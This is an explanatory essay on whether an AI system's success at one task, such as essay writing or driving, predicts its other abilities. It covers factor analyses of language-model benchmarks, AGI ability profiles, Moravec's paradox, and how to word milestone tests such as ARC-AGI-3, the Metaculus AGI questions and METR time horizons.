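Students who get an A in history usually get good marks in other subjects too. If the same were true of machines, success at driving or essay writing would be good evidence of a machine's other abilities, even if nobody knew how it did the task. How well one ability predicts others depends a good deal on which machines one compares.

### What one test reveals about a person

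People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated, such as defining words and rotating shapes in the mind. Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904, and psychologists call it a positive manifold. The most widely used model of human abilities, Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, arranges them in three layers. *M3GIA* (2024) describes these as more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom, 16 broad ones such as visual processing in the middle, and a general factor called *g* at the top, which accounts for the correlations between tests.

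Suppose that scores on two tests follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.6, and a pupil scores two standard deviations above average on one of them, better than about 98% of pupils. The best guess for the other test is 0.6 × 2, or 1.2 standard deviations above average, which is better than about 88% of pupils. That guess may be far off, but the chance that the pupil is above average on the second test has risen from 50% to about 93%. An examiner can therefore learn a lot from one hard test about how the pupil would do on others.

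The correlations don't prove that a single thing in the brain causes them. Spearman's critic Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that they would also appear if each test drew on many small abilities and different tests shared some of them. An examiner can ignore this dispute, because a person's score on one test predicts their scores on others either way. But the prediction relies on people being built alike, which isn't true of machines. If Deep Blue, a pocket calculator, Page's essay-marking program and a Waymo taxi were each tested on all four of their specialities, each would come first in one test and score zero in the others, so the correlations between tests would be negative.

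### The general factor in language models

Language models resemble each other much more than those four machines do, and their scores do form a positive manifold. Researchers study it with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden scores that could explain why many visible scores rise and fall together. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), David Ilić and Gilles Gignac applied this method to the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics, and found a general factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that this factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. In people, the general factor usually accounts for somewhat less than half.

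Other samples give broadly similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a general factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. In *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024), a single component explained 75% of the variation across eight tests in Danish. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) is a partial exception, as it found three factors across 29 models, which were comprehension, reasoning and predicting the next word. But comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with word prediction, so a model strong in one was usually fairly strong in the others.

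Correlations between language models' scores on different tasks may not show that the models have something like *g*, because the samples mix small models with large ones. In a school with pupils from 5 to 15, shoe size would predict vocabulary very well, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. A model's size and the amount of computation used to train it may similarly raise its scores on many tasks. Ilić and Gignac found that larger models had higher general scores, with diminishing returns, though size explained only about a quarter of the variation. They also left open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning what a model has already learned.

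The 591 models also provide less evidence than their number suggests. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) reasonably calls them "nominally distinct", since developers often make new models by adjusting an existing one. Testing a hundred adjusted copies of one model is more like testing that model repeatedly than testing a hundred separate models.

Even a perfect correlation would not show that a machine that can do one task can do another. Suppose three models score 50, 70 and 90 out of 100 on history essays and 1, 2 and 3 out of 100 on picture puzzles. The correlation is 1, but the best essay writer still fails at the puzzles. A correlation measures whether the models that do better on one task also do better on the other, while a milestone is supposed to indicate what a machine can do. The difference matters less in people, because nearly everyone who can write a good essay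 can also do everyday tasks such as finding the kitchen in a house.

Test scores may not even predict how a model behaves on similar practical tasks. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* cites an experiment in which researchers ranked language models by their answers to psychological questionnaires written for people. The rankings did not match the models' behaviour on related tasks. Models that gave more sexist or racist answers tended to behave in less sexist or racist ways on the tasks.

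### The same puzzle in words and in pictures

Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use on people and gave each in text and in images. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, the test-taker works out which item completes a pattern. In another test, the player looks for tokens hidden in boxes and has to remember which boxes are worth opening. The third is a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. Ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did better with text than with images on all three tests.

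People showed the opposite pattern on the matrices. They solved about 81% of the picture puzzles, according to an earlier study, but only 43% of a multiple-choice text version, on which GPT-5 solved 54%. In the box game, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 out of 1 when the researchers added a written description to the image, although the description contained no new information. The models also had the complete history of their moves, while people who played from memory still did well on the images. The human samples had only 9 to 11 people, so the exact percentages mean little. But the gap between text and images shows that a model's score on one form of a test can be a poor predictor of its score on another form of the same test.

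### An ability profile for AI

A more direct approach is to list the main human mental abilities and test a machine on each. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from CHC theory and weights them equally, so a total score of 100% means AGI.

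| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

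Writing is worth three of the ten points for reading and writing, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got all three. Their total scores were 27% and 57%, so for these two models the writing score does not help predict the rest of the profile. The writing standard is fairly low, since the sample task is a paragraph on the benefits of exercise, but the essay in the 2016 survey was not very demanding either.

Several of the low scores are for abilities that a driver needs. GPT-5 scored zero on visual reasoning, searching a complex scene and reaction time, and one point out of four on visual working memory, which includes keeping track of one's location. Neither model could store new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that users can overlook this when they give a model a huge amount of text, because the model seems to remember until the next session. A Waymo car would presumably score well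 on reaction time and perception but zero on writing.

The total depends on judgement because Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of supplying a fixed test, so different graders could reach different scores. They accept that other weights would also be reasonable, and that the total could mislead, since a system could score 90% with no long-term memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the simple average for a similar reason and proposes a measure that reflects how even the abilities are. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root, for example, would give GPT-5 a total of zero, because at least one of its scores is zero.

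Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, are more optimistic about the gaps. They report that on part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, the 2024 model GPT-4o scored 43.8%, GPT-5 scored 70.8% and people scored 88.9%. They expect that ordinary engineering will close most gaps and that only long-term memory will need a breakthrough. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, puts the chance of a model scoring above 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident.

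Hendrycks and colleagues don't seem to have published a full profile of those newer models. In August 2026, their website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the table can't show how uneven the best current models are. At Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) proposed a similar list of ten faculties, with human performance on the same tasks as the standard. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced the proposal in March, along with a public competition to create the tests, many of which did not yet exist.

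### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec observed that it is easier to program a computer to play checkers than to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old, which became known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing, moving and avoiding each other for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made these skills so efficient that people hardly notice using them. Abstract reasoning is so recent that people are still bad at it, and it feels difficult. Engineers who judge a task's difficulty by how hard it feels will therefore underestimate the difficulty of perception and movement and overestimate that of abstract reasoning.

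This fits essays and driving quite well. Writing is about five thousand years old, and pupils find essays hard. Driving is newer, but it relies on the ancient skills of seeing and moving among others, which a learner brings to the first lesson. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* raises the question, in its subtitle, of how teenagers learn to drive 10,000 times faster than Waymo. Part of the answer must be that the comparison counts only the time since the first driving lesson, when the teenager has already spent sixteen years learning how things move.

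Moravec's paradox has exceptions. Software could recognise objects in photographs well before it could write a good essay, although sight is far older than writing. People also remember the tasks that fit the pattern more readily than those that don't, such as predicting the weather a month ahead, which is hard for both people and machines, or telling a circle from a square, which is easy for both. And a driverless taxi service opened to the public in 2020, three years before the most defensible date for the essay milestone. The difference left to explain is that machines can write on almost any school topic but can still drive on only some roads.

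Tests of language models in the physical world are only beginning. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, introduced a test in which models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. A month earlier, it had previewed a test with real robot arms.

### Why essays came before unrestricted driving

A difference in training data is the most obvious alternative to Moravec's explanation. People have published an enormous amount of writing, including essays much like those a teacher wants, and a model can learn directly from it. Nobody had a comparable collection of driving. Carmakers have since recorded a great deal of it, but the most useful recordings are rare. A participant in *If AGI is imminent, why can't I hail a robotaxi?*, a forum discussion, doubts that Tesla had even a hundred examples of its software causing a crash.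 Tesla had many examples of drivers taking over, but nervous drivers often do so when nothing is wrong. Companies add simulated crashes, which help only as far as the simulation resembles a real street.

A shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. Tesla is behind Waymo, even though Tesla's customers have driven far more miles with its software than Waymo's cars have driven without anyone at the wheel.

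Another participant in the discussion distinguishes average performance from worst-case performance. Language models have improved very quickly on average, but they still occasionally make absurd mistakes. A self-driving car has to be good enough even at its worst, whereas scientists can produce valuable work despite making many mistakes.

Essay writing can be tested faster than driving. A developer can generate a thousand essays overnight, have people or another model judge them, and change the system the next day. A driving error that kills someone once in 50 million miles takes a fleet months or years to find, and testing on the road may injure people. Faster computers help with simulation but don't speed up road testing.

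A car also has to act at once, using computers it carries, whereas a data centre can spend longer working on an essay. *AGI is easier than robotaxis*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that a network ten times larger would add tens of thousands of dollars to the price of a Tesla and cut its range by 6%. The post also argues that a network small enough to run in a Tesla is about the size of an ant's brain and probably can't drive as well as a person. A commenter in the other discussion compares the car's computer to a mouse's brain, which suggests that such comparisons are loose. Waymo's crash record is good evidence that a computer in a car can be powerful enough for the streets Waymo serves, though Waymo's computers and sensors differ from Tesla's.

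Regulation has affected where and when driverless taxi services opened, but it doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Some participants blame it because companies need permission to run driverless taxis in California, while OpenAI needed none to release ChatGPT. If regulation were the main obstacle, though, a car able to drive anywhere should at least exist in private tests or operate in a country with looser rules, and no company has shown one.

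Tolerance of error is probably the most important explanation. It accounts for the slow testing and much of the regulation of self-driving cars. It also explains why models could write good essays while they were still inventing references, since an essay can be good despite a mistake that would ruin a legal filing. Training data better explains why good essays came so suddenly, because developers got them by training models to predict text in general, without a separate essay project.

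### Two opposite inferences from driving

The slow progress of driverless cars has led some people to conclude that AGI must be far away, and others to conclude that it may arrive before driverless cars do. Both arguments date from before driverless taxis became common, so readers can check them against what has happened since.

Brooks made the pessimistic argument in 2019. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, had said that driverless cars would join the roads over "30 to 50 years". Brooks reasoned that a machine with human-level general intelligence could drive, so AGI could not arrive before driverless cars. If they took until at least 2049, AGI would take at least that long, and probably much longer, because driving was "a very low bound".

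The conclusion follows if AGI must include driving and 2049 is the earliest date for driving, but both assumptions are doubtful. Hendrycks and colleagues leave motor skills out of their definition, so a system could score 100% without being able to steer a car. Urmson was describing how long self-driving cars would take to spread. A reader replied to Brooks with other interviews in which Urmson expected small services within five years. Brooks correctly answered that these services would not be Level 5, but how fast the cars spread depends on factories and customers as well as on the machines' ability.

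A forecast that engineers will need 30 years to build self-driving cars assumes that they won't have AGI to help them. If AGI arrived in ten years, it could help design the cars, and self-driving might follow soon afterwards. A commenter on *AGI is easier than robotaxis* makes this point by imagining a few AGIs that send a finished design to a factory. So the forecast can't be evidence against AGI in ten years unless one has already ruled that out.

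Brooks's specific predictions have a mixed record. He correctly predicted that Tesla would have no autonomous taxis at the end of 2020, by which time Musk had promised a million. He said a real autonomous taxi should have no safety driver, let the public choose a destination and pay, and share ordinary streets with human drivers. Waymo's taxis now meet these conditions within its service areas. He also thought autonomy would need changes to roads and other infrastructure, but Waymo maps the streets without changing them.

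Slow progress at driving was a poor guide to progress at writing. Someone who had concluded from the troubles of self-driving cars in 2019 that machines were decades away from writing good history essays would have been proved wrong within about four years.

In *Rethinking “driverless cars”*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reached a conclusion much like Brooks's. He was responding to reports that workers at Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, had to intervene every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive replied that this was how often cars asked for help, not how often they got it. Marcus likened a car that depends on a call centre to one with a human driver ready to take over from inside. He argued that if real self-driving was still so hard after more than $100 billion of investment, hopes of AGI soon were "likely wildly unrealistic".

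Marcus expected people to regard the whole industry as an "epic fail" within a few years. General Motors gave up on Cruise's taxis, but Waymo's business has grown. Waymo's cars get remote help about once every 200 miles, which is 40 to 80 times less often than the figure for Cruise, though the two companies may not count the same events. Marcus also thought remote help was too slow for fast roads, but Waymo's cars use freeways. His scepticism about Level 5 has held up. Part of his complaint about safety data has also held up, because even the best crash comparisons include cars that had some human help.

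*AGI is easier than robotaxis* argues that AGI may come before robotaxis. The post defines robotaxis as at least a million fairly normal taxi rides a day with no human watching and ready to take over, and AGI as a program that could replace a remote worker and do every important remote task better than the best people. According to the post, developers can make a language model larger by buying more chips, and most of its mistakes are forgivable. Robotaxis, by contrast, face limits on onboard computers and strict regulation, and one bad crash can threaten a whole company. AI might also automate AI research first, and researchers could then use it to build AGI before they turned to taxis.

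The post considers the objection that a remote worker needs many more skills than a driver, at least one of which is probably harder than driving. The definition strengthens this objection. People have already steered Tesla's taxis remotely, so a remote worker can drive. A program better than the best people at every task a remote worker can do should therefore be able to drive too, apart from delays in the connection.

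The post may also exaggerate how forgiving office work is. If a project has 100 steps and a program gets each one right 99% of the time, it will finish the project without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Unlike a driver who has crashed, a worker can often check a step and repeat it, but a program can do this only if it detects the mistake. Another commenter argues that employers hire people largely to handle unusual cases, in offices as well as on roads.

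As of late 2026, neither self-driving cars nor general AI has reached the threshold the post set. Waymo gives about 51,000 rides a day in California, and Baidu's figure from October 2025 works out to about 36,000 a day. The total is less than a tenth of a million, though it leaves out Waymo's rides in other states and those of smaller companies. No program is better than the best people at every remote task either. The post's argument about crashes has held up well, since Cruise lost its California permit in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, but the argument about onboard computers has held up less well.

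The post's author also changed position twice in the comments. On learning that Cruise's total mileage was growing about tenfold a year, the author expected a million rides a day in 2025. After the reports about remote help, the original view seemed right again. A few facts about one taxi company changed the expected order, though none of them concerned language models. Both inferences treat driving and general intelligence as points on one scale, so that slow progress towards one is evidence about the other. Different kinds of ability correlate only weakly in machines, which is a good reason to doubt this.

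### General-purpose models behind the wheel

That correlation could increase if the same models start to both write essays and drive cars. *EMMA* (2024) describes a Waymo research system built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model of language and images. EMMA answers questions about images from the car's cameras, rather than passing information through the usual chain of specialised parts. When asked where the car should go, it writes a series of positions as text, and it can write out its reasoning first.

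EMMA matched or beat specialised systems on several benchmarks. A single version trained to plan a path, detect objects and map the road did as well as or better than separate versions trained for each task. This is modest evidence that ability at one driving task helps with another. But the tests used recorded data, so they did not show that EMMA could safely drive a taxi. It could process only a few images at a time, did not use lidar or radar, and needed a lot of computing power.

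Waymo has since moved some of this approach into its main system. In December 2025, it described software with a fast part that combines camera, lidar and radar data, and a slower part, trained using Gemini, that interprets unusual scenes. Waymo gave the example of a burning vehicle, where the lane might be clear but a sensible driver would avoid it. To fit the software into a car, Waymo trains smaller networks to imitate larger ones. General-purpose models therefore now contribute to driving, but the system also uses sensors, maps and driving data that no chatbot has.

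This complicates but doesn't overturn the view that engineers solved driving by narrow means. Waymo opened its public service four years before the EMMA paper, and the IIHS study covers 50 million miles driven through December 2024, before Waymo described the newer system. Narrow methods were probably enough for a good safety record on selected streets. General knowledge may matter more for rare scenes and unfamiliar cities, where the argument that driving requires general intelligence was always most plausible. Waymo could test this by simulating drives in a city its software has never seen, with and without the part trained using Gemini, and reporting the difference in performance.

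## How to choose a milestone task

Many of the disputes over driving and essays come from loosely worded milestones. Nobody agreed in advance which streets a self-driving car had to handle, how much remote help it could have, or how many good essays a machine had to write. Better wording would have made it much easier to agree on whether a machine had succeeded, though it would not have settled what a success implies about general intelligence.

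### Seven things to settle beforehand

A pass rule states what a judge must observe to declare that a machine has done the task. DARPA's second desert race had a good one because judges could observe whether a vehicle with nobody aboard finished the course within ten hours. "A car that drives itself" is not a pass rule, so Brooks can deny that such a car exists even though Waymo carries passengers without a human driver.

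The rule should state how often the machine has to succeed. A machine that writes a good essay nine times out of ten would be useful, but a car that crashed on one trip in ten would be too dangerous to use. The required success rate also determines how many attempts the test needs. To be 95% confident that a machine fails less than a fraction *f* of the time, judges need about 3/*f* attempts without a failure, by the same calculation as for fatal crashes. That is 30 essays if *f* is one in ten, and three million trips if it is one in a million.

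The range of conditions is where, when and on what material the machine has to work. Judges should pick test cases from the whole range, because convenient cases can be unrepresentative. *Measuring what Matters* gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problem writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score doesn't predict how it would do with larger numbers.

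Whoever proposes a milestone should also look hard for a narrow method that could pass it. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a limited check of this kind on its benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. A program pressed buttons at random for up to a million steps, to make sure that luck couldn't beat any level after the introductory one. A similar check for essay marking would have been to test how well a program could do by counting words and commas. Page tried this in the 1960s, but as a way to mark essays rather than as a warning about the test. Failing to find a narrow method is only weak evidence that none exists, as chess showed.

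Protection against training on the test means making sure a machine has not already learned the answers. Keeping the test secret may not be enough. The official tests for the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks used private puzzles, but these resembled the published ones, so a developer could have a model generate, solve and learn from millions of similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the puzzles' colours correctly in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC-AGI. This suggests that the model had trained on ARC-AGI or similar puzzles. The designers concluded that hidden tests must also differ in kind from the public examples. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its main index so that AI companies can't train on most of it, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

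A milestone should separate what is feasible from what companies sell and what the law permits. Companies can sell a product under an ambitious name before it works, as Tesla did, and regulators can keep a working machine off the market. The 2016 survey isolated feasibility by asking when a top lab could build the system within a year, but nobody can observe that directly. A public demonstration is a better basis for dating the milestone, with the dates of sale and legal approval recorded separately.

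Finally, people who think a pass would be a sign of something else should write down what they expect a pass to predict. Hofstadter did this for chess, and his prediction was specific enough for Deep Blue to prove it wrong. Someone who sees essay writing as a sign of general intelligence could predict that the first machine to pass will also learn an invented board game from its rulebook as quickly as a sixteen-year-old.

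The table applies these criteria to the three tasks as people usually described them.

| Criterion | Driving in ordinary traffic | Marking essays | Writing a school essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rule | Poor: "self-driving" had several meanings | Good: agreement with human markers, though which mark to match is disputable | Fair: "high grades", but no grade or grader named |
| Reliability | Poor: none stated, though crash rates can now supply it | Good: tests use thousands of essays | Poor: one essay would do |
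| Range of conditions | Poor: unstated | Fair: known, but usually only a few questions | Poor: one example question |
| Resists narrow methods | Fair: poor on prepared streets, better for driving anywhere | Poor: counting surface features was enough | Good: no narrow system is known to have earned high grades |
| Protection against training on the test | Fair: traffic keeps changing, but companies can study a city first | Fair: new essays, but on questions the program has learned to mark | Poor: many similar essays are in print |
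| Feasible, sold and permitted kept apart | Poor in public debate, good in the survey | Good: programs could do it decades before exam boards relied on them | Good in the survey, but hard to observe |
| Prediction written beforehand | None agreed | None agreed | None agreed |

Adding up these ratings would be misleading, because careful measurement can't make up for measuring the wrong thing. Marking does best on the criteria for careful measurement, but it is the weakest of the three as a sign of general intelligence, because a program can pass without understanding anything.

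### How often benchmark makers do this

Benchmark makers often skip these steps too. For *Measuring what Matters*, Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About a third included a human baseline, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

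Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers define the ability they want to measure, test only that ability, choose representative items, and check whether models were trained on them. They also recommend studying models' errors, which could have helped with both milestones. If a model loses marks on a history essay because it misread the question, the essay is partly a test of reading. They apply their checklist to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and find it generally valid. But models do significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, which suggests that some were trained on the originals.

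The review leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review, and its judgements were not very consistent. Two reviewers independently assessed a random sample of 46 articles, and their agreement averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what random answers would give. Both were experts using the same list of questions, so clear wording alone doesn't ensure that two judges will agree.

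### Rewriting the 2016 questions

Forecasting sites call the written rules for deciding whether an event has happened its resolution criteria. People look for loopholes in them. Alexander describes forecasters who put immense effort into arguing over the rules, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* complains that participants in prediction markets are constantly gaming them. A rewritten essay question might read:

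> An AI system passes if it writes good answers to at least 45 of 50 essay questions from history exams for 16- to 18-year-olds. An exam board writes the questions after the developers have stopped changing the system, and keeps them secret until the test. Nobody helps the system, and its first complete answer to each question counts. Two examiners mark each essay, mixed in with real candidates' essays, without knowing which ones the system wrote. An answer is good if the average of their marks would have put it in the top quarter of the previous year's candidates. An answer fails if it cites a source that doesn't exist or copies 30 consecutive words without acknowledgement. AI detector results and the cost of running the system don't affect whether it passes.

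The truck question needs more, because it covers a whole occupation:

> An automated truck fleet passes if it carries freight for a year on 100 routes that a judge picks at random from those a national haulier used the year before. The developers have one week to prepare for each route. The trucks run at the hours and in the weather in which the haulier's drivers work. The system does everything a driver would, including inspecting the vehicle, securing the load and placing warning triangles. Staff may tell it where to deliver, as a dispatcher would, but may not steer it or help it interpret the road. An auditor confirms with 95% confidence that the fleet has fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than the haulier's drivers on those routes. The auditor also confirms that the fleet breaks traffic laws no more often than they do, and that each delivery costs less, counting all staff and equipment.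 A test fleet counts even if nobody is selling the system.

| Added clause | What it settles |
|---|---|
| 45 of 50 essays | Whether one lucky essay is enough |
| Top quarter of candidates | What "high grades" means |
| Examiners who don't know | Whether opinions about AI can affect the marks |
| First complete answer | Whether a person may pick the best of twenty |
| Secret questions, system fixed first | Whether the developers could have prepared the answers |
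| No false sources, no long copied passages | What counts as cheating |
| AI detectors ignored | Whether "plagiarism detectors" includes newer software |
| Everything a driver would do | Whether driving alone is enough |
| Routes by lot, one week to prepare | Whether a few well-studied motorways are enough |
| No help interpreting the road | Where dispatching ends and remote assistance begins |
| Crashes and traffic violations | What "better" means, and whether passing a stopped school bus counts if nobody is hurt |
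| All staff and equipment | What "more cheaply" means |
| A test fleet counts | Whether the machine has to be on sale |

The thresholds are arbitrary, but their implications are clear. If a system's successes on different questions are independent, it has about a 5% chance of reaching 45 out of 50 if it writes a good answer 80% of the time, and about a 96% chance if it does so 95% of the time.

For the trucks, suppose the haulier's drivers had police-reportable crashes once every 300,000 miles, the rate given earlier for typical American vehicles. A fleet with no crashes would need to drive about 900,000 miles to pass. Twenty trucks each driving 1,000 miles a day would cover that distance in 45 days. If the trucks crashed half as often as people, they would need about 3.6 million miles and would typically have six crashes along the way. That would take the same fleet about six months, so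 the one-year test is practical. Proving that the trucks cause fewer deaths would take far longer, and would have to be a separate milestone.

Both rewrites give up the survey's idea of feasibility and require a demonstration instead, which could come a year or more after the task becomes feasible. Although the truck rule doesn't require a commercial service, the fleet still needs permission to drive on public roads, so the law can delay that milestone. The essay standard is also stricter than the original, and none of the essay tests described earlier fully meets it, though the Reading experiment comes closest.

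The organisers of such a test should first give two judges the rules and a few past or invented cases, and see where they disagree. The judges might disagree, for example, about whether a depot worker who straps down the load is helping the truck. The organisers can then fix the wording before any company has an interest in the result.

### The Metaculus bundles

One way to make a milestone harder for narrow systems is to require several different tasks. Metaculus, a site that scores people's forecasts, has two well-known questions about general AI that do this. The easier is Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, which later had the more modest title *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). A single system has to do four things:

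1. Pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot competition. Judges hold text conversations and try to tell the machine from a person.
2. Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences that are ambiguous unless the reader knows something about the world.
3. Do as well as the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university admissions test, from images of the pages.
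4. Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

The harder question requires expert-level answers on many subjects, success in programming interviews, assembling a model, and passing a tougher Turing test. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies these criteria for a prediction market, describes the test as a two-hour conversation with images and audio as well as text. In 2025, Metaculus forecasters' median dates for the two definitions of general AI were more than five years apart, at November 2027 for the easier question and June 2033 for the harder one.

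A bundle of tasks is stronger evidence than a single task, but less so when the tasks are related. If a narrow system had one chance in five of passing each of four unrelated tests, it would have one chance in 625 of passing them all. But a language model that is good at Winograd schemas is probably good at SAT mathematics too, so the real chance is much higher. Metaculus also requires a "unified" system, which must be able to do things like explain its answers and report on its progress in the game. This rules out four separate programs packaged together, though judges could still disagree about how much integration is enough.

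The weaknesses of the Metaculus question are mostly in its details. A system can have no more than nine SAT papers in its training data. This is sensible in principle, but a modern model learns from so much text that its developers may struggle to show they complied. A very capable system could then fail because its developers couldn't prove what it was trained on, whereas a new exam would test it fairly whatever its training data. Metaculus also accepts a confident, credible statement from the developers instead of a demonstration, even though they may have a lot to gain from making such a statement. If people disagree about the result, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses settle it by majority vote.

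The Turing test is the least certain of the four requirements. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that it is the hardest because it is the only one where people actively try to make the machine fail. Its difficulty therefore depends on how good the judges are and whom the machine competes with. For its own forecasts, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) specified that the judges make a good-faith effort to unmask the machine, and that the human competitor is in the top 5% of people and can consult experts.

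Neither bundle specifies what else a passing system should be able to do. *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a small play-money market on Manifold, raises the concern that a rigid model, unable to develop new abilities for itself, could pass even the harder bundle. Traders gave this sort of outcome a 76% chance, though there were too few of them for the number to mean much. The concern is still reasonable, since success at a bundle of known tasks doesn't show that a system can learn unfamiliar ones.

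### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 directly tests performance on unfamiliar tasks, following Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills. Each game appears as a grid of coloured cells, and the player has a few keys and sometimes a pointer. The player is not told the controls or the goal. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols. To find pairs of games that were too similar, the designers checked whether one short program could solve both.

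Under the benchmark's explicit pass rule, an AI system must average no more actions than people do on private games it is seeing for the first time. ARC Prize set the human standard by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best models scored below 1%.

On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that shows the model each screen and passes on its moves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The other keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories into summaries. With that harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort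 set to none, far above its best result with the standard one.

OpenAI had already found the same effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the two memory features raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. With the official software, the model had to work out the game again at every move and gradually lost access to its earliest moves.

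Both results are legitimate, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and believes a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. But pupils can remember their earlier reasoning during an exam, and OpenAI uses the same memory features in its ordinary products and did not make them for these games. If the milestone is about what a complete system can do, the higher score is the relevant one. This choice is like deciding whether a car may use remote help, and judges should make it before they know the results.

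Leaving out the harness also makes comparisons misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. The fair comparison was Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

"Human level" also needs a careful definition. ARC Prize says people can solve all the games, but a typical person wouldn't necessarily score 100%. OpenAI, which benefits from a lower human standard, estimates from the published logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

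ARC Prize said in advance that a near-perfect score would not prove a system was an AGI. It has kept to this, noting that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. It had also expected AI to keep needing more actions than people, and admitted that this was wrong when Astra beat the human standard on 96% of levels. It hasn't predicted what else a model that passes can do. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes how each version of the benchmark addresses weaknesses that progress on the previous one revealed. Openly replacing a benchmark is different from denying that a machine passed the old one, though it can look like moving the goalposts.

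### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task a model can do, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. METR has people and models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the model's chance of success as the tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

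A model's time horizon depends heavily on the reliability required. Using METR's data, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, but an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes. METR's curve implies that the odds of success on a task of length *t* are (*T*/*t*)<sup>*k*</sup>, where *T* is the 50% horizon. For this model, the two figures give a *k* of about 0.59. If the same curve held at higher levels, the model would be 95% reliable only on tasks of about five minutes, and 99% reliable on tasks of about 20 seconds. These extrapolations go well beyond what the tests can support, but they show how much work Karpathy's later nines could take.

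Anyone can turn a time horizon into a milestone task by choosing a task length and a reliability, such as an 80% horizon of one working week. The main advantage of a time horizon over the 2016 essay question is that it shows progress before a system reaches the threshold, while a judge who only waits for a pass learns nothing from a near success.

The measurement also depends on the set of tasks. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) added tasks and changed its testing software, which shifted every estimate somewhat. It re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. A month later, METR (2026) reported that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, so METR needed much longer ones. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. METR has since said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable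 with its current tasks, so the measure is now least precise for the most capable models.

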